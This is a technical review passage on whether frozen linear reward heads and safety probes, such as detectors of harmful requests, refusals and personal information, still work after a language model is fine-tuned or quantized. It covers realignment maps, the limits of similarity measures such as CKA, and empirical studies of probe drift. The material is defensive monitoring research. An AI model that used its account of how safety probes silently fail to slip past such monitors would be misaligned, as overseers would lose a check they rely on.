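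A constant shift before the normalisation is also no longer constant after it, because each response has its own divisor. For example, if responses X and Y have u = (2, 1) and u = (1, 3), with v = (1, 0) and b = 0, their normalised scores are 1.26 and 0.45. Subtracting 3 from both second coordinates is a constant shift at right angles to v. X becomes (2, −2) and scores 1.00, while Y becomes (1, 0) and scores 1.41. This reverses their order, although the shift would not change the scores from a head reading u directly.

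Language models use this effect to adjust their confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that lengthen the state by writing into directions that have almost no direct effect on the word scores. The final normalisation then scales all the word scores down together, so the model becomes less confident but ranks the words as before. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that the effect disappears in models without the normalisation. The ranking stays the same because all the word scores come from one state and are divided by the same number. A reward head scores each response from a separate state, so if a new backbone lengthens one response's state more than another's, the first response's score moves closer to b and the order of the two can change.

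The normalisation keeps changes of scale from affecting a reward head's score, but it also makes the score sensitive to movement perpendicular to the head's direction. Such movement doesn't change the score of a probe on a middle layer. Probe results on shifts and scale therefore apply only roughly to reward heads.

### The head that undoes the change

If A is invertible and e is zero, some head on the new backbone reproduces every old score. Solving the drift equation for the old representation gives h = A⁻¹(h′ − c). Substituting this into r = w·h + b gives a new head with

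w* = (A⁻¹)ᵀw and b* = b − w*·c

Lee and Kondor state the same result for probes in general. When the coordinates change, the probe has to change in the opposite way for its scores to stay the same.

For the rotation of −30°, w* is (0.87, −0.50). The rotation turned X into (2.23, −0.13) and Y into (2.37, 2.10). The new head scores them 2.00 and 1.00, as before. The negative weight on the second coordinate cancels the reward for length.

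### Fitting the map from unlabelled text

A is unknown in practice, but a developer who still has the old backbone can estimate how to reverse it. In realignment, the developer runs the same N texts through both backbones to get N pairs of vectors (h_i, h′_i), then fits a map M and an offset m so that Mh′ + m is close to h. The frozen head then scores w·(Mh′ + m) + b. The texts need no labels, because the old representation is the target. However, both vectors in a pair must come from the same text. Duan found that shuffling the pairs made frozen probes much worse instead of repairing them.

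Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large weights. With k_i and k′_i for the vectors after subtracting their averages, it minimises

Σ‖Mk′_i − k_i‖² + λ‖M‖²

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

M = S(S′ + λI)⁻¹, with S = Σ k_i k′_iᵀ and S′ = Σ k′_i k′_iᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, and m is the average of h minus M times the average of h′.

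Orthogonal Procrustes finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises Σ‖Qk′_i − k_i‖² subject to QᵀQ = I. If the singular value decomposition of S is UDVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and D diagonal, the solution is Q = UVᵀ. Procrustes can't undo shrinkage because Q preserves lengths. If the new backbone has halved every vector, the realigned scores are still half as far apart as the original scores.

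An unconstrained map has d + 1 unknowns for each coordinate of h, including the offset, and each pair gives one equation per coordinate. Determining the map therefore takes at least d + 1 pairs, or 4,097 at a width of 4,096, and more if the remainder is noisy. A Procrustes map has about half as many free parameters in total, but fixing its rotation in every direction still takes roughly d pairs.

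Ridge and Procrustes differ most when pairs are scarce. Ridge maps any direction the texts didn't cover to zero, so it can erase information the head uses. Procrustes keeps the length of every vector, and Shire and Kim used the version that changes the vectors least. They fitted both maps on 1,000 stored prompts, far fewer than 4,096, and checked whether a frozen probe's false-positive rate returned to within a factor of 1.5 of its target. The rate stayed outside that range in all 27 comparisons using ridge and in 13 of 27 using Procrustes. The shortage of pairs may explain part of the difference.

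Maystre, Ortega Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *When Embedding Models Meet*, also found that Procrustes did better than an unconstrained map. They trained classifiers to predict film genres from one version of a recommender's vectors and applied them unchanged to later versions. The test favoured Procrustes because rotating the vectors doesn't change the recommender's training objective. They also prove that if the two versions' dot products differ by δ (root mean square), the average squared distance after Procrustes is at most √(2d)·δ, or about 90δ at a width of 4,096. For vectors of length 1, the average squared distance after the best rotation is never above 2, so at that width the bound adds information only when δ is below about 0.02.

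For a single head, ridge realignment simplifies further, because multiplying out Mᵀw gives exactly the head that ridge regression finds when it predicts the old scores from the new representations. A developer therefore needs only the stored texts and their old scores, not the old vectors or backbone. Procrustes still needs the old vectors, because it uses every coordinate of h to find the rotation. For a reward head, the pairs should be taken after the final normalisation, where the head takes its input, and the texts should be prompts with responses that vary in the property the head scores.

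### Misread information and lost information

These repairs work only if the new representation still contains what the head was scoring. In the rotation example it does, so refitting the head corrects the scores. Suppose instead that A sets the first coordinate to zero, so that X becomes (0, 1) and Y becomes (0, 3). A is no longer invertible, and no refitted head can recover quality because the vectors now hold only length.

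Refitting the head is the standard way to tell whether the representation has lost information or the old head is misreading it. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) fits the best linear head before and after a change, and counts only the difference between their results as forgetting in the representation. By this test, much apparent forgetting is misreading by the old head. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), training on later tasks reduced a model's accuracy on its first task from 0.548 to 0.000, and a new linear head on the same frozen backbone raised it to 0.415. Duan found that retraining safety probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

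Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, sorted individual features of image classifiers by what happened to them after further training. A feature might still be active, reappear once a least-squares map translated the new representation into the old one, or be predictable only by a separate classifier. They called a feature lost only if none of these held. The least-squares map restored many features that seemed to have disappeared, and a nonlinear map did no better.

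Information can also be partly lost. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested how well a linear head could recognise one class of images. The head reached 98.2% on the original network and 45.1% on a network retrained without that class. Features learned for other classes presumably helped keep the second figure well above zero.

None of these experiments used a reward head, and their results may be too optimistic for one, because a backbone without reward training may never have held the information the head needs. However, information lost at the last layer may still be present in other layers. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, new heads on two early layers reached 0.669 and 0.662, better than the original model.

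A refitted reward head can also appear to recover information that the new representation no longer contains. If the representation encodes only length, and the better response is usually the longer one, the refitted head will score length and still rank most test pairs correctly. Testing it on edits that change a response's quality but not its length would reveal the problem.

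## What similarity measures can and cannot say about a head

A developer who has both backbones can also compare their representations without using the head. Zhao and colleagues did this and reported a CKA of about 0.94 at the final layer of a fine-tuned model. Even a CKA this high is weak evidence that a particular frozen head still works.

### Three measures and what they ignore

Suppose a developer runs the same n texts through both backbones. The old representations form the rows of a matrix X, and the new ones form the rows of Y. All three measures first subtract each column's average.

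Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in the old space and a direction in the new one along which the texts' positions correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For representations of width d this gives d correlations, and a common summary is the average of their squares:

R²_CCA = (ρ_1² + … + ρ_d²) / d

Linear CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, is

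CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Procrustes distance is what remains after the best rotation or reflection Q of the new representations:

D² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. Researchers often rescale X and Y to a norm of 1 first, so that D² lies between 0 and 2.

| Change to the representation | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Frozen head's score |
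|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shift for every text | Same | Same | Same | Changes, unless the shift is perpendicular to w |
| Uniform rescaling | Same | Same | Same, if rescaled first | Changes |
| Rotation or reflection A | Same | Same | Same | Changes, unless Aᵀw = w |
| Other invertible linear map A | Same | Can change | Can change | Changes, unless Aᵀw = w |
| Movement perpendicular to w that differs between texts | Can change | Can change | Can change | Same |

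In general, each of the first four changes affects a frozen head's output, so even a perfect similarity score does not guarantee that the head keeps its meaning. In the earlier rotation example, linear CKA is 1 for both rotations, but only one of them puts the worse response first. A reflection that flips w reverses the order of every pair, yet similarity is still perfect on all three measures.

Similarity measures that ignore geometry also can't show whether a head keeps its meaning. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar if they contain the same information about the input, so any invertible change preserves similarity, even one that changes the head's outputs.

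Small samples can also inflate similarity scores. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as CCA, gives the same result for every representation at least as wide as the number of texts. CCA is therefore useless for comparing representations of width 4,096 on 1,000 texts. CKA does better but is also biased, and *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns of spurious similarity when the number of features is large relative to the number of samples. For two unrelated matrices of random noise with 4,096 columns and one row for each of n texts, CKA is about 4,096/(n + 4,096), or 0.80 for 1,000 texts and 0.98 for 100. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. Debiased versions of CKA, the subject of *Correcting Biased Centered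 Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), are meant to remove this inflation.

### A property in a low-variance direction

Kornblith and colleagues also write CKA in terms of principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which the texts vary:

CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j c_ij² / (√Σλ_i² · √Σμ_j²)

Here λ_i and μ_j are the variances along component i of the old representation and component j of the new one, and c_ij is the correlation between the texts' positions along the two. The measure weights each match by the product of the two variances, so components with little variance hardly affect the result.

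Suppose that a representation has two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and that the head reads only the second. A new backbone sets the second direction to zero. Every response now gets the same score, b, and no refitted head can recover the property. Yet

CKA = 99² / (√(99² + 1²) · 99) ≈ 0.99995

The squared Procrustes distance, after rescaling, is 0.01 out of a possible 2. As a fraction of its range, this change is about a hundred times as large as CKA's, but it is still easy to overlook. R²_CCA falls to 0.5 because CCA gives both directions equal weight.

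*AttnDiff* (2026), a method for recognising language models derived from one another, gives a general bound on how far CKA can fall. The fall is at most 2ε², where ε is the relative change in the table of dot products between all pairs of texts, after centring. In the example ε is about 0.01, so CKA can fall by at most 0.0002. The method relies on ε being small for related models. This helps to trace a model's origin, but it also means we should expect a high CKA after fine-tuning whether or not a head has kept its meaning.

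Small components can matter in real networks. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) connected pairs of image classifiers through linear maps that passed only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Maps trained for accuracy outperformed maps chosen to preserve the most variance, so the largest components were not the most useful ones.

Joint training may make a reward head less exposed to this problem than a probe, because it adds variance along w. But in a mixed set of texts, much of the variance probably comes from differences between prompts, which don't affect how responses to the same prompt are ranked.

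### High scores for damaged representations

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tried a version of this deletion on a real network, the early Transformer language model BERT. They removed the principal components of its last layer, starting with the smallest, and at each stage trained a new linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They called a distance detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights.

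| Measure | Components removed before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then (80% at first) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA showed a detectable change. The weighted form of CCA responded earlier but was prone to false alarms. It gave a greater distance between the seventh layers of two models with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

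Ding and colleagues retrained the probe at every stage, so its accuracy measures only how much information remained, not whether the original probe would still have worked.

CKA can't check a realignment map either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted linear maps between Pythia language models and then applied a random rotation to the result. CKA stayed the same because it depends on the two sets of representations, not on the map. R², the share of variance the map explains, fell to about −0.96, much worse than always predicting the average. A rule that accepted a map if either CKA or R² exceeded 0.5 passed 12 of 20 cases where there was no genuine correspondence.

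Higher similarity scores can even accompany more disagreement between models. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet and found that global similarity measures were higher for images on which the models disagreed than for those on which they agreed.

### Low scores for representations that still work

The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered what happens when one group of inputs moves away from the rest. As the distance grows, CKA approaches

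ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/q · √P

where ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is that group's average vector before the move, q is the average squared length of all the vectors, and P is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλ_i)²/Σλ_i². If the group is a single input of typical length out of 10,000, and P is 100, the limit is about 0.001. One outlier can therefore reduce CKA almost to zero while the other 9,999 vectors stay where they were.

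Davari and colleagues then tested this on an image classifier's last-layer representations of 10,000 images. They fitted a linear classifier to these representations, then moved some of them in a direction that crossed none of the linear classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell towards zero, but the same linear classifier still labelled more than 90% of the images correctly with either set. This experiment is the closest of these to a frozen reward head, because the linear classifier stayed fixed.

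The final normalisation partly protects a reward head's input from outliers, because it limits how far any single text's representation can move. The representations of a whole group of texts can still move together, for instance if a new backbone separates code from prose more sharply.

In another experiment, Davari and colleagues trained a network so that the CKA values between its layers formed whatever pattern they chose, including a picture of a Christmas tree. Accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.5%.

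Csiszárik and colleagues joined an image classifier to itself through a linear map and trained the map to lower CKA without losing accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, separately trained networks of a similar type had an average CKA of 0.92 after a fitted map translated one into the other. When they trained a map between two different networks for performance, CKA fell as performance improved.

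Such drops can happen without deliberate manipulation. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how irrelevant noise lowers CKA between otherwise identical representations. Repetition also lowers it. If a representation has 100 equally variable features and a new backbone copies one of them many times, CKA falls towards 0.1, although every feature is still present. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring CKA arbitrarily close to zero between networks that compute the same function.

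### How well the measures track performance

CKA became popular because it is good at finding corresponding layers in different networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks from different random starting weights and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. The most similar layer according to CKA was the corresponding one 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 10.6% for R²_CCA. In Transformers, every measure did reasonably well. The result supports using CKA to match layers, but the experiment didn't test whether a readout from those layers still works.

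Ding and colleagues tested that more directly by correlating each distance with the change in a network's performance. In the deletion experiment, the rank correlation with lost probe accuracy was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for weighted CCA. When they compared 100 fine-tuned BERT models on unfamiliar sentences designed to defeat a shortcut, the correlations were lower, at 0.46, 0.55 and 0.57 respectively. On a stress test with numbers, no measure had a correlation above 0.12.

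The best measure also depends on the kind of damage. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a study in which CKA and Procrustes tracked behaviour better than CCA when neurons were deleted from image networks.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) ran the broadest comparison, with 24 measures, six tests and 14 network architectures. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even for language models, it did not reliably track how similarly the models behaved. Among BERT models fine-tuned for sentiment with different random seeds, CKA correlated at 0.48 with similarity in the models' predicted probabilities, but at −0.06 with similarity in their accuracy.

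One of the six tests resembles the problem of a head that scores length instead of helpfulness. Klabunde and colleagues trained models on data with an artificial feature that predicted the correct label with varying reliability, then checked whether each measure could group the models by the reliability of that shortcut. A score of 1 means perfect grouping. In the examples they report in detail, CKA scored 1.00 for an image network but only 0.38 for BERT, where no measure exceeded 0.64.

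More recent results are no more encouraging. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reran *ReSi*'s prediction tests with new measures that compare several layers at once. One raised a correlation on the sentiment data from −0.06 to 0.43 but lowered another correlation on the same data from 0.48 to 0.40. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) trained probes on eight vision models to predict physical measurements. Across the 28 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the difference in probe accuracy was 0.03. One pair with a CKA of 0.88 differed by 0.033 in R², while another with a CKA of 0.41 differed by 0.008.

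None of these studies used a reward head. *ReSi* examined the vectors that each model's final classifier takes as input, and a reward head takes its input from the same place, but every model kept the classifier trained with it. Most of the other tests retrained their probes. The measures would probably be worse at predicting whether a frozen head still works after the model changes, because a frozen head can't adjust to a rotation the way a retrained probe can.

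CKA also gives each layer only one value after an update, but the update can affect heads on that layer very differently. No better general measure can remove this limit. Duan found that fine-tuning on safety data left a probe for refusals fairly stable, while fine-tuning on privacy data did the most damage to probes for private information.

### An average over many readouts

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, showed exactly what CKA says about linear readouts. Their argument has four steps:

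1. Choose a target z, which assigns one number to each text.
2. Fit the best linear readout of z from each representation separately. With the penalty on large weights that leads to CKA, the two sets of weights are proportional to Xᵀz and Yᵀz.
3. Measure how well the two readouts agree by the dot product of their predictions, which is proportional to zᵀXXᵀYYᵀz.
4. Average over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The result is proportional to ‖YᵀX‖², the top line of CKA.

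Dividing by the geometric mean of each network's agreement with itself then gives CKA. A different penalty in step 2 gives R²_CCA.

CKA therefore measures how well readouts fitted separately to each network agree, averaged over random targets. It doesn't measure how a frozen reward head will behave, because that head keeps its old weights and has only one target. In the low-variance example, let the target z be the old head's scores. The best readout from the new representation predicts zero for every text, so the agreement for this target is zero, even though the normalised average is 0.99995.

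Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the targets on which the two networks agree most and least. The minimum agreement is little use here because it is never above zero when the texts outnumber the two representations' combined dimensions. In that case, there are targets that neither representation can predict at all. Harvey and colleagues leave the choice of meaningful fixed targets to future work.

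They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between readouts, but the reverse need not hold. For a single head, if a developer applies the best rotation before using the frozen head, the average squared error in the centred scores is at most ‖w‖²D²/n, with D² computed without rescaling. In the low-variance example, D²/n and the variance of the original scores are both 1, so the bound doesn't rule out the head losing everything, which is what happens. A Procrustes distance is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the variance along w, not just the total variance.

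### What a low score can warn of

CKA can still be a useful warning. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied CLIP, a model that can classify images by matching them to written class names, without being trained on those classes. Fine-tuning on one dataset can damage this ability on others. The share of the ability left at the end of training had a correlation of 0.959 with CKA after the first of six epochs, and 0.960 with CKA at the end.

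This setup is closer to a frozen head than most of the evidence above, because classification depends on how image vectors line up with vectors for the class names rather than on a newly trained probe. But the damage varied widely, with some settings preserving 97% of the original accuracy on one dataset and others only 22%. The result therefore shows that CKA can rank fine-tuning runs by how much harm they do, at least when they start from the same model, but not that it can detect a small drift in one head.

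A sudden drop in similarity can also expose a mistake, such as taking vectors from the wrong layer, or from the wrong token after the chat template changes. A high score makes realignment worth trying. According to *Contravariance Theory*, high linear CKA implies that a rotation with rescaling, or a ridge map, can match the two representations closely overall. The match may still miss a low-variance direction that the head needs.

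### Weighting the comparison along w

Kornblith and colleagues note that their formula can use weights other than the variances. For a reward head, the natural choice is to weight each direction by how much it contributes to the score. In the limit, only the old and new scores, Xw and Yw, remain. Each is a single column, so the linear CKA between them is their squared correlation.

The correlation is better than its square, because the square is also 1 when the new head reverses every ranking. Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation gives the simple comparison of two heads described earlier, which ignores scale.

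A second measure, the R² of a head refitted to the old scores, can show whether the information is still there. It is computed on texts that the refit didn't use. After a pure rotation, R² can reach 1 even though the frozen head's scores have changed. After the deletion in the low-variance example, R² is about zero.

Measuring how far the average representation moves along w can also help show where a change comes from. Shire and Kim preregistered the prediction that, for the same amount of training, fine-tuning on safety data should shift representations in a direction more nearly parallel to a safety probe's weights than general fine-tuning does.

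## Fine-tuning the backbone under a frozen head

Similarity scores give only indirect evidence of whether a frozen head still works. A direct test is to fine-tune the backbone, leave the linear layer unchanged and measure its accuracy again. Several studies from 2026 do this with probes rather than reward heads. The effect on accuracy ranges from almost no change to a drop to chance level, and the reasons for this variation suggest what to expect of a reward head.

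### Twelve updates to two models

Duan ran the largest test, on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations (in synthetic prompts) and requests that a model should refuse. The refusal probes used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests (killing a Python process) share alarming words with harmful ones (killing a person). Duan trained every probe on the activation at the prompt's last token, at six layers, with five subsamples of the training data.

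Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained respectively on general instructions, safety data and rewriting text to remove personal information, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter trained on safety data. Three of the quantized versions existed only for Qwen, so there were 21 updated models and 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, update, property, layer and subsample. A fall in AUC of at least 0.05 counted as a big drop, and a final AUC below 0.70 counted as a failure.

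| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

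The contrast holds at any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, with quantization below 7% and every form of LoRA above 35%. A likely reason is that quantization methods are designed to keep a model's outputs the same, while fine-tuning is meant to change them.

These percentages are less certain than the number of cells suggests. The 1,680 fine-tuned cells come from only eight adapters, four for each model, and the merged versions are nearly identical to the separate ones. The five subsamples also share most of their data. Chance in a single training run is probably not the main cause of the changes, though, since three safety adapters trained with different random seeds gave median changes within 0.024 of each other.

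The higher rate for QLoRA may reflect the training data as much as the quantized backbone. Duan trained the QLoRA adapters only on safety data, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of data. One of the three, personal-information data, lowered the AUC of the harmfulness probes by only 0.017.

Results also varied widely by property. The overall rates for each property understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells come from quantized models. The last column below excludes those cells, and gives a range where Duan's totals don't show which property accounts for the 16 big drops under quantization.

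| Property | Median AUC before | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 31% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 8% | 8–12% |

Some of this spread comes from the AUC scale. If the scores of both classes follow normal distributions of equal width, then

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

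where d′ is the distance between the two classes' average scores, in standard deviations, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A refusal probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose about 35% of its d′ before its AUC falls by 0.05. A personal-information probe that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. But the difference in fragility is real, because the median drops correspond to losses of roughly 31% of d′ for personal information and 8% for refusal.

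Duan suggests that personal information may lie in low-variance directions, which fine-tuning can displace more easily. If so, CKA would also be insensitive to it. Another possible cause is that two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models on this kind of text.

### Predicting and repairing the failures

Duan also trained models to predict the change in AUC from facts that a developer has before testing the updated backbone, such as the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy and the distance between the two classes. For a family of updates absent from the training data, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. The figures were 0.67 and 0.62 for an unseen property, and 0.67 and 0.64 for an unseen model.

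A developer can use such a predictor to choose which probes to test first. When only 30% of the probes could be tested, testing them in the learned order found up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives did. The predictor is much less useful for choosing which probes to skip, particularly on a new model, where it hardly beat the lookup table. A predictor for reward heads would also need a record of past failures, and no one seems to have published such a record.

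Repair worked better than prediction. Retrained probes had already recovered almost all of the lost AUC, which suggested that most of the information was still present. Duan then tried realignment on 216 cells, using unlabelled prompts kept out of the tests to fit one map for each combination of model, update and layer. The probe had not degraded enough to need repair in 105 cells, and realignment succeeded in all the other 111, so no cell needed a new threshold, a few new labels or full retraining.

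However, the rule for success was lenient, since realignment only had to recover half of the lost AUC or bring the AUC above 0.70. A probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, with most of its loss unrepaired. Typical results were much better. Personal-information probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and harmfulness probes to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Replacing the fitted map with a random rotation made the probes much worse, so the improvement came from the fitted map.

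These figures summarize the best label-free result for each property, so individual cells may have done worse. They also measure agreement with the labels, not with the old scores. When Shire and Kim required the false-positive rate to return to near its target, realignment often failed.

### Large rotations with little loss

Tsatsos found much less damage after much heavier training. The study used four base models of 7 to 32 billion weights and two successors of each. One successor is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made through distillation, by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its stronger R1 model. The other is the chat model made by the base model's own developer.

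For each base model, Tsatsos trained a probe to separate safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied it unchanged to both successors. A second test used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound toxic. Tsatsos also measured how far the safety direction had rotated. This direction runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Successor | Rotation | Change in AUC, XSTest | Change in AUC, OR-Bench |
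|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model | 30.5° to 35.1° | −0.011 to +0.010 | −0.015 to +0.042 |
| Chat model | 17.1° to 33.6° | −0.006 to +0.027 | +0.011 to +0.053 |

The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC. The measured changes are small, but one distilled model's interval on XSTest extends to a loss of 0.045, and the true interval is wider. On OR-Bench, which has more prompts, no interval extends beyond a loss of 0.026.

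Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every family. This could matter for reward heads, which often respond to length. Fine-tuning might change how much length counts towards a frozen head's score, even if the intended property counts as much as before.

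A frozen probe's AUC can also hold steady while the probe fits the backbone less well. In all eight cases, new probes trained on the successors beat the original probes on the base models, so the classes had become easier to separate. The frozen probes gained only part of this improvement. For Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe's AUC rose from 0.899 on the base model to 0.926 on the chat model, where a new probe reached 0.951. The frozen probe kept about 88% of the available separation, and the improvement in the backbone more than offset the loss.

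Neither Duan nor Tsatsos reports how closely the old and new scores agree on individual prompts, so even the gains in AUC are not evidence that a probe kept its meaning.

### Why the results differ

Duan's and Tsatsos's experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Training | Small LoRA adapters | Distillation or the developer's full post-training |
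| Property | Four properties | Safe and unsafe requests |
| Layer | Six fixed layers | The layer that worked best on the base model |
| Token | Last token of the prompt in chat format | Average of the last eight tokens of the bare prompt |

The property being probed explains much of the disagreement. Duan's refusal probes used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos's probes and also hardly changed, with a median drop of 0.005 and no failures. Most of Duan's large drops came from probes for personal information and harmfulness. However, Tsatsos's probes also held up on OR-Bench, which resembles Duan's harmfulness data more than XSTest does, so the property can't be the whole explanation.

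The choice of layer explains less. Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe, based on the difference between the class averages, at every layer of every model. Its worst loss was 0.030, which is not a big drop.

The choice of token looks more important. Tsatsos's eight tokens belong to the user's request, while the last token in chat format normally belongs to the template that follows the request. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the two kinds of position in six base models and their post-trained versions, using probes that distinguish German texts written by people from texts written by AI. At the tokens of the text, probes moved between the two versions of a model lost at most 0.15 d′ on average at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9 d′.

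For a probe with a d′ of 2, a loss of 0.15 in d′ lowers the AUC from 0.92 to 0.90. A loss of 0.7 lowers it to 0.82, and a loss of 1.9 lowers it to 0.53, which is close to chance. Many of Laubrock's probes on the text itself separated the classes perfectly, which could hide small losses. On short chat messages, where separation was imperfect, the largest loss for any model was only 0.16.

In four of the six families, newly trained probes at the last token also did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training. In those cases the information had become harder to recover, so the mismatch between the old probe and the changed model was not the only problem.

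Laubrock also copied activations between the base and fine-tuned versions of two models and measured how well the models then judged authorship. From layer 14 of 32 upwards, copying the text's activations made no difference. Copying those of the tokens after the text transferred much or all of the effect of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had mainly changed how later tokens take up information from the text, which would explain why a probe on the last token is more fragile.

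Post-training a base model may also help a frozen probe more than adapting a finished chat model does. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) supports this idea, reporting that new probes for the truth of statements had 13% to 40% lower error on the chat versions of seven Qwen2.5 models than on the base versions. Such improvements can offset a frozen probe's poorer fit to the changed model, as they did for Tsatsos. Duan's retrained probes typically only returned to about their old accuracy, so there was no improvement to offset the poorer fit.

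Reinforcement learning can change a backbone very little or a lot. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base models' activations, and no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.002. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed another model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their probe predicted which item a prompt had paired with a given name. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

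The gap between 0.714 and 0.792 shows that the frozen probe had become a poor fit for the later checkpoints. It is less clear how much information the backbone lost, because another measurement on the same training run found no trend in a refitted probe's accuracy.

How a probe is fitted could also matter, but the evidence is thin. With fewer training prompts than dimensions, many weight vectors separate the classes equally well. Some put weight on directions that the training data barely determine, and fine-tuning can move the activations along those directions. Tsatsos's rescaling keeps a few very large coordinates from dominating the probe, but neither study isolates its effect. An abstract published by MATS, an AI safety research fellowship, attributes some poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models partly to simple transformations of the representation, and proposes probes that such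 transformations don't affect.

Reward heads resemble Duan's probes more than Tsatsos's in the ways that seem to matter. They use the last token, which comes after the text they score, and they sit at the top of the network, where Laubrock found the largest losses. Duan also compared probes on responses with probes on prompts in 12 cells, and the AUC fell by 0.082 for responses and 0.030 for prompts. Comparing responses to the same prompt protects a reward head only from shifts that the responses share. If fine-tuning changes how the last token takes up information about each response, the shift will usually differ from one response to another.

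### Continued training and lost information

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports the most severe result. Probes fitted to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. The experiments mainly used very small models. Some were eight-layer transformers of width 256, trained from scratch on templated stories, and others were versions of Pythia-160M.

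The information had survived, however. An affine map (a linear map plus an offset) restored the original performance in all nine cases that Dingeto tested, six of which used probes from a model with different random starting weights. Fitting the map required about 7,000 pairs of activations and no labels.

Dingeto then restricted the map to find out what kind of change had occurred. A rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it took a non-rotational change in 16 to 64 dimensions. Procrustes would therefore have failed to recover much of the lost accuracy.

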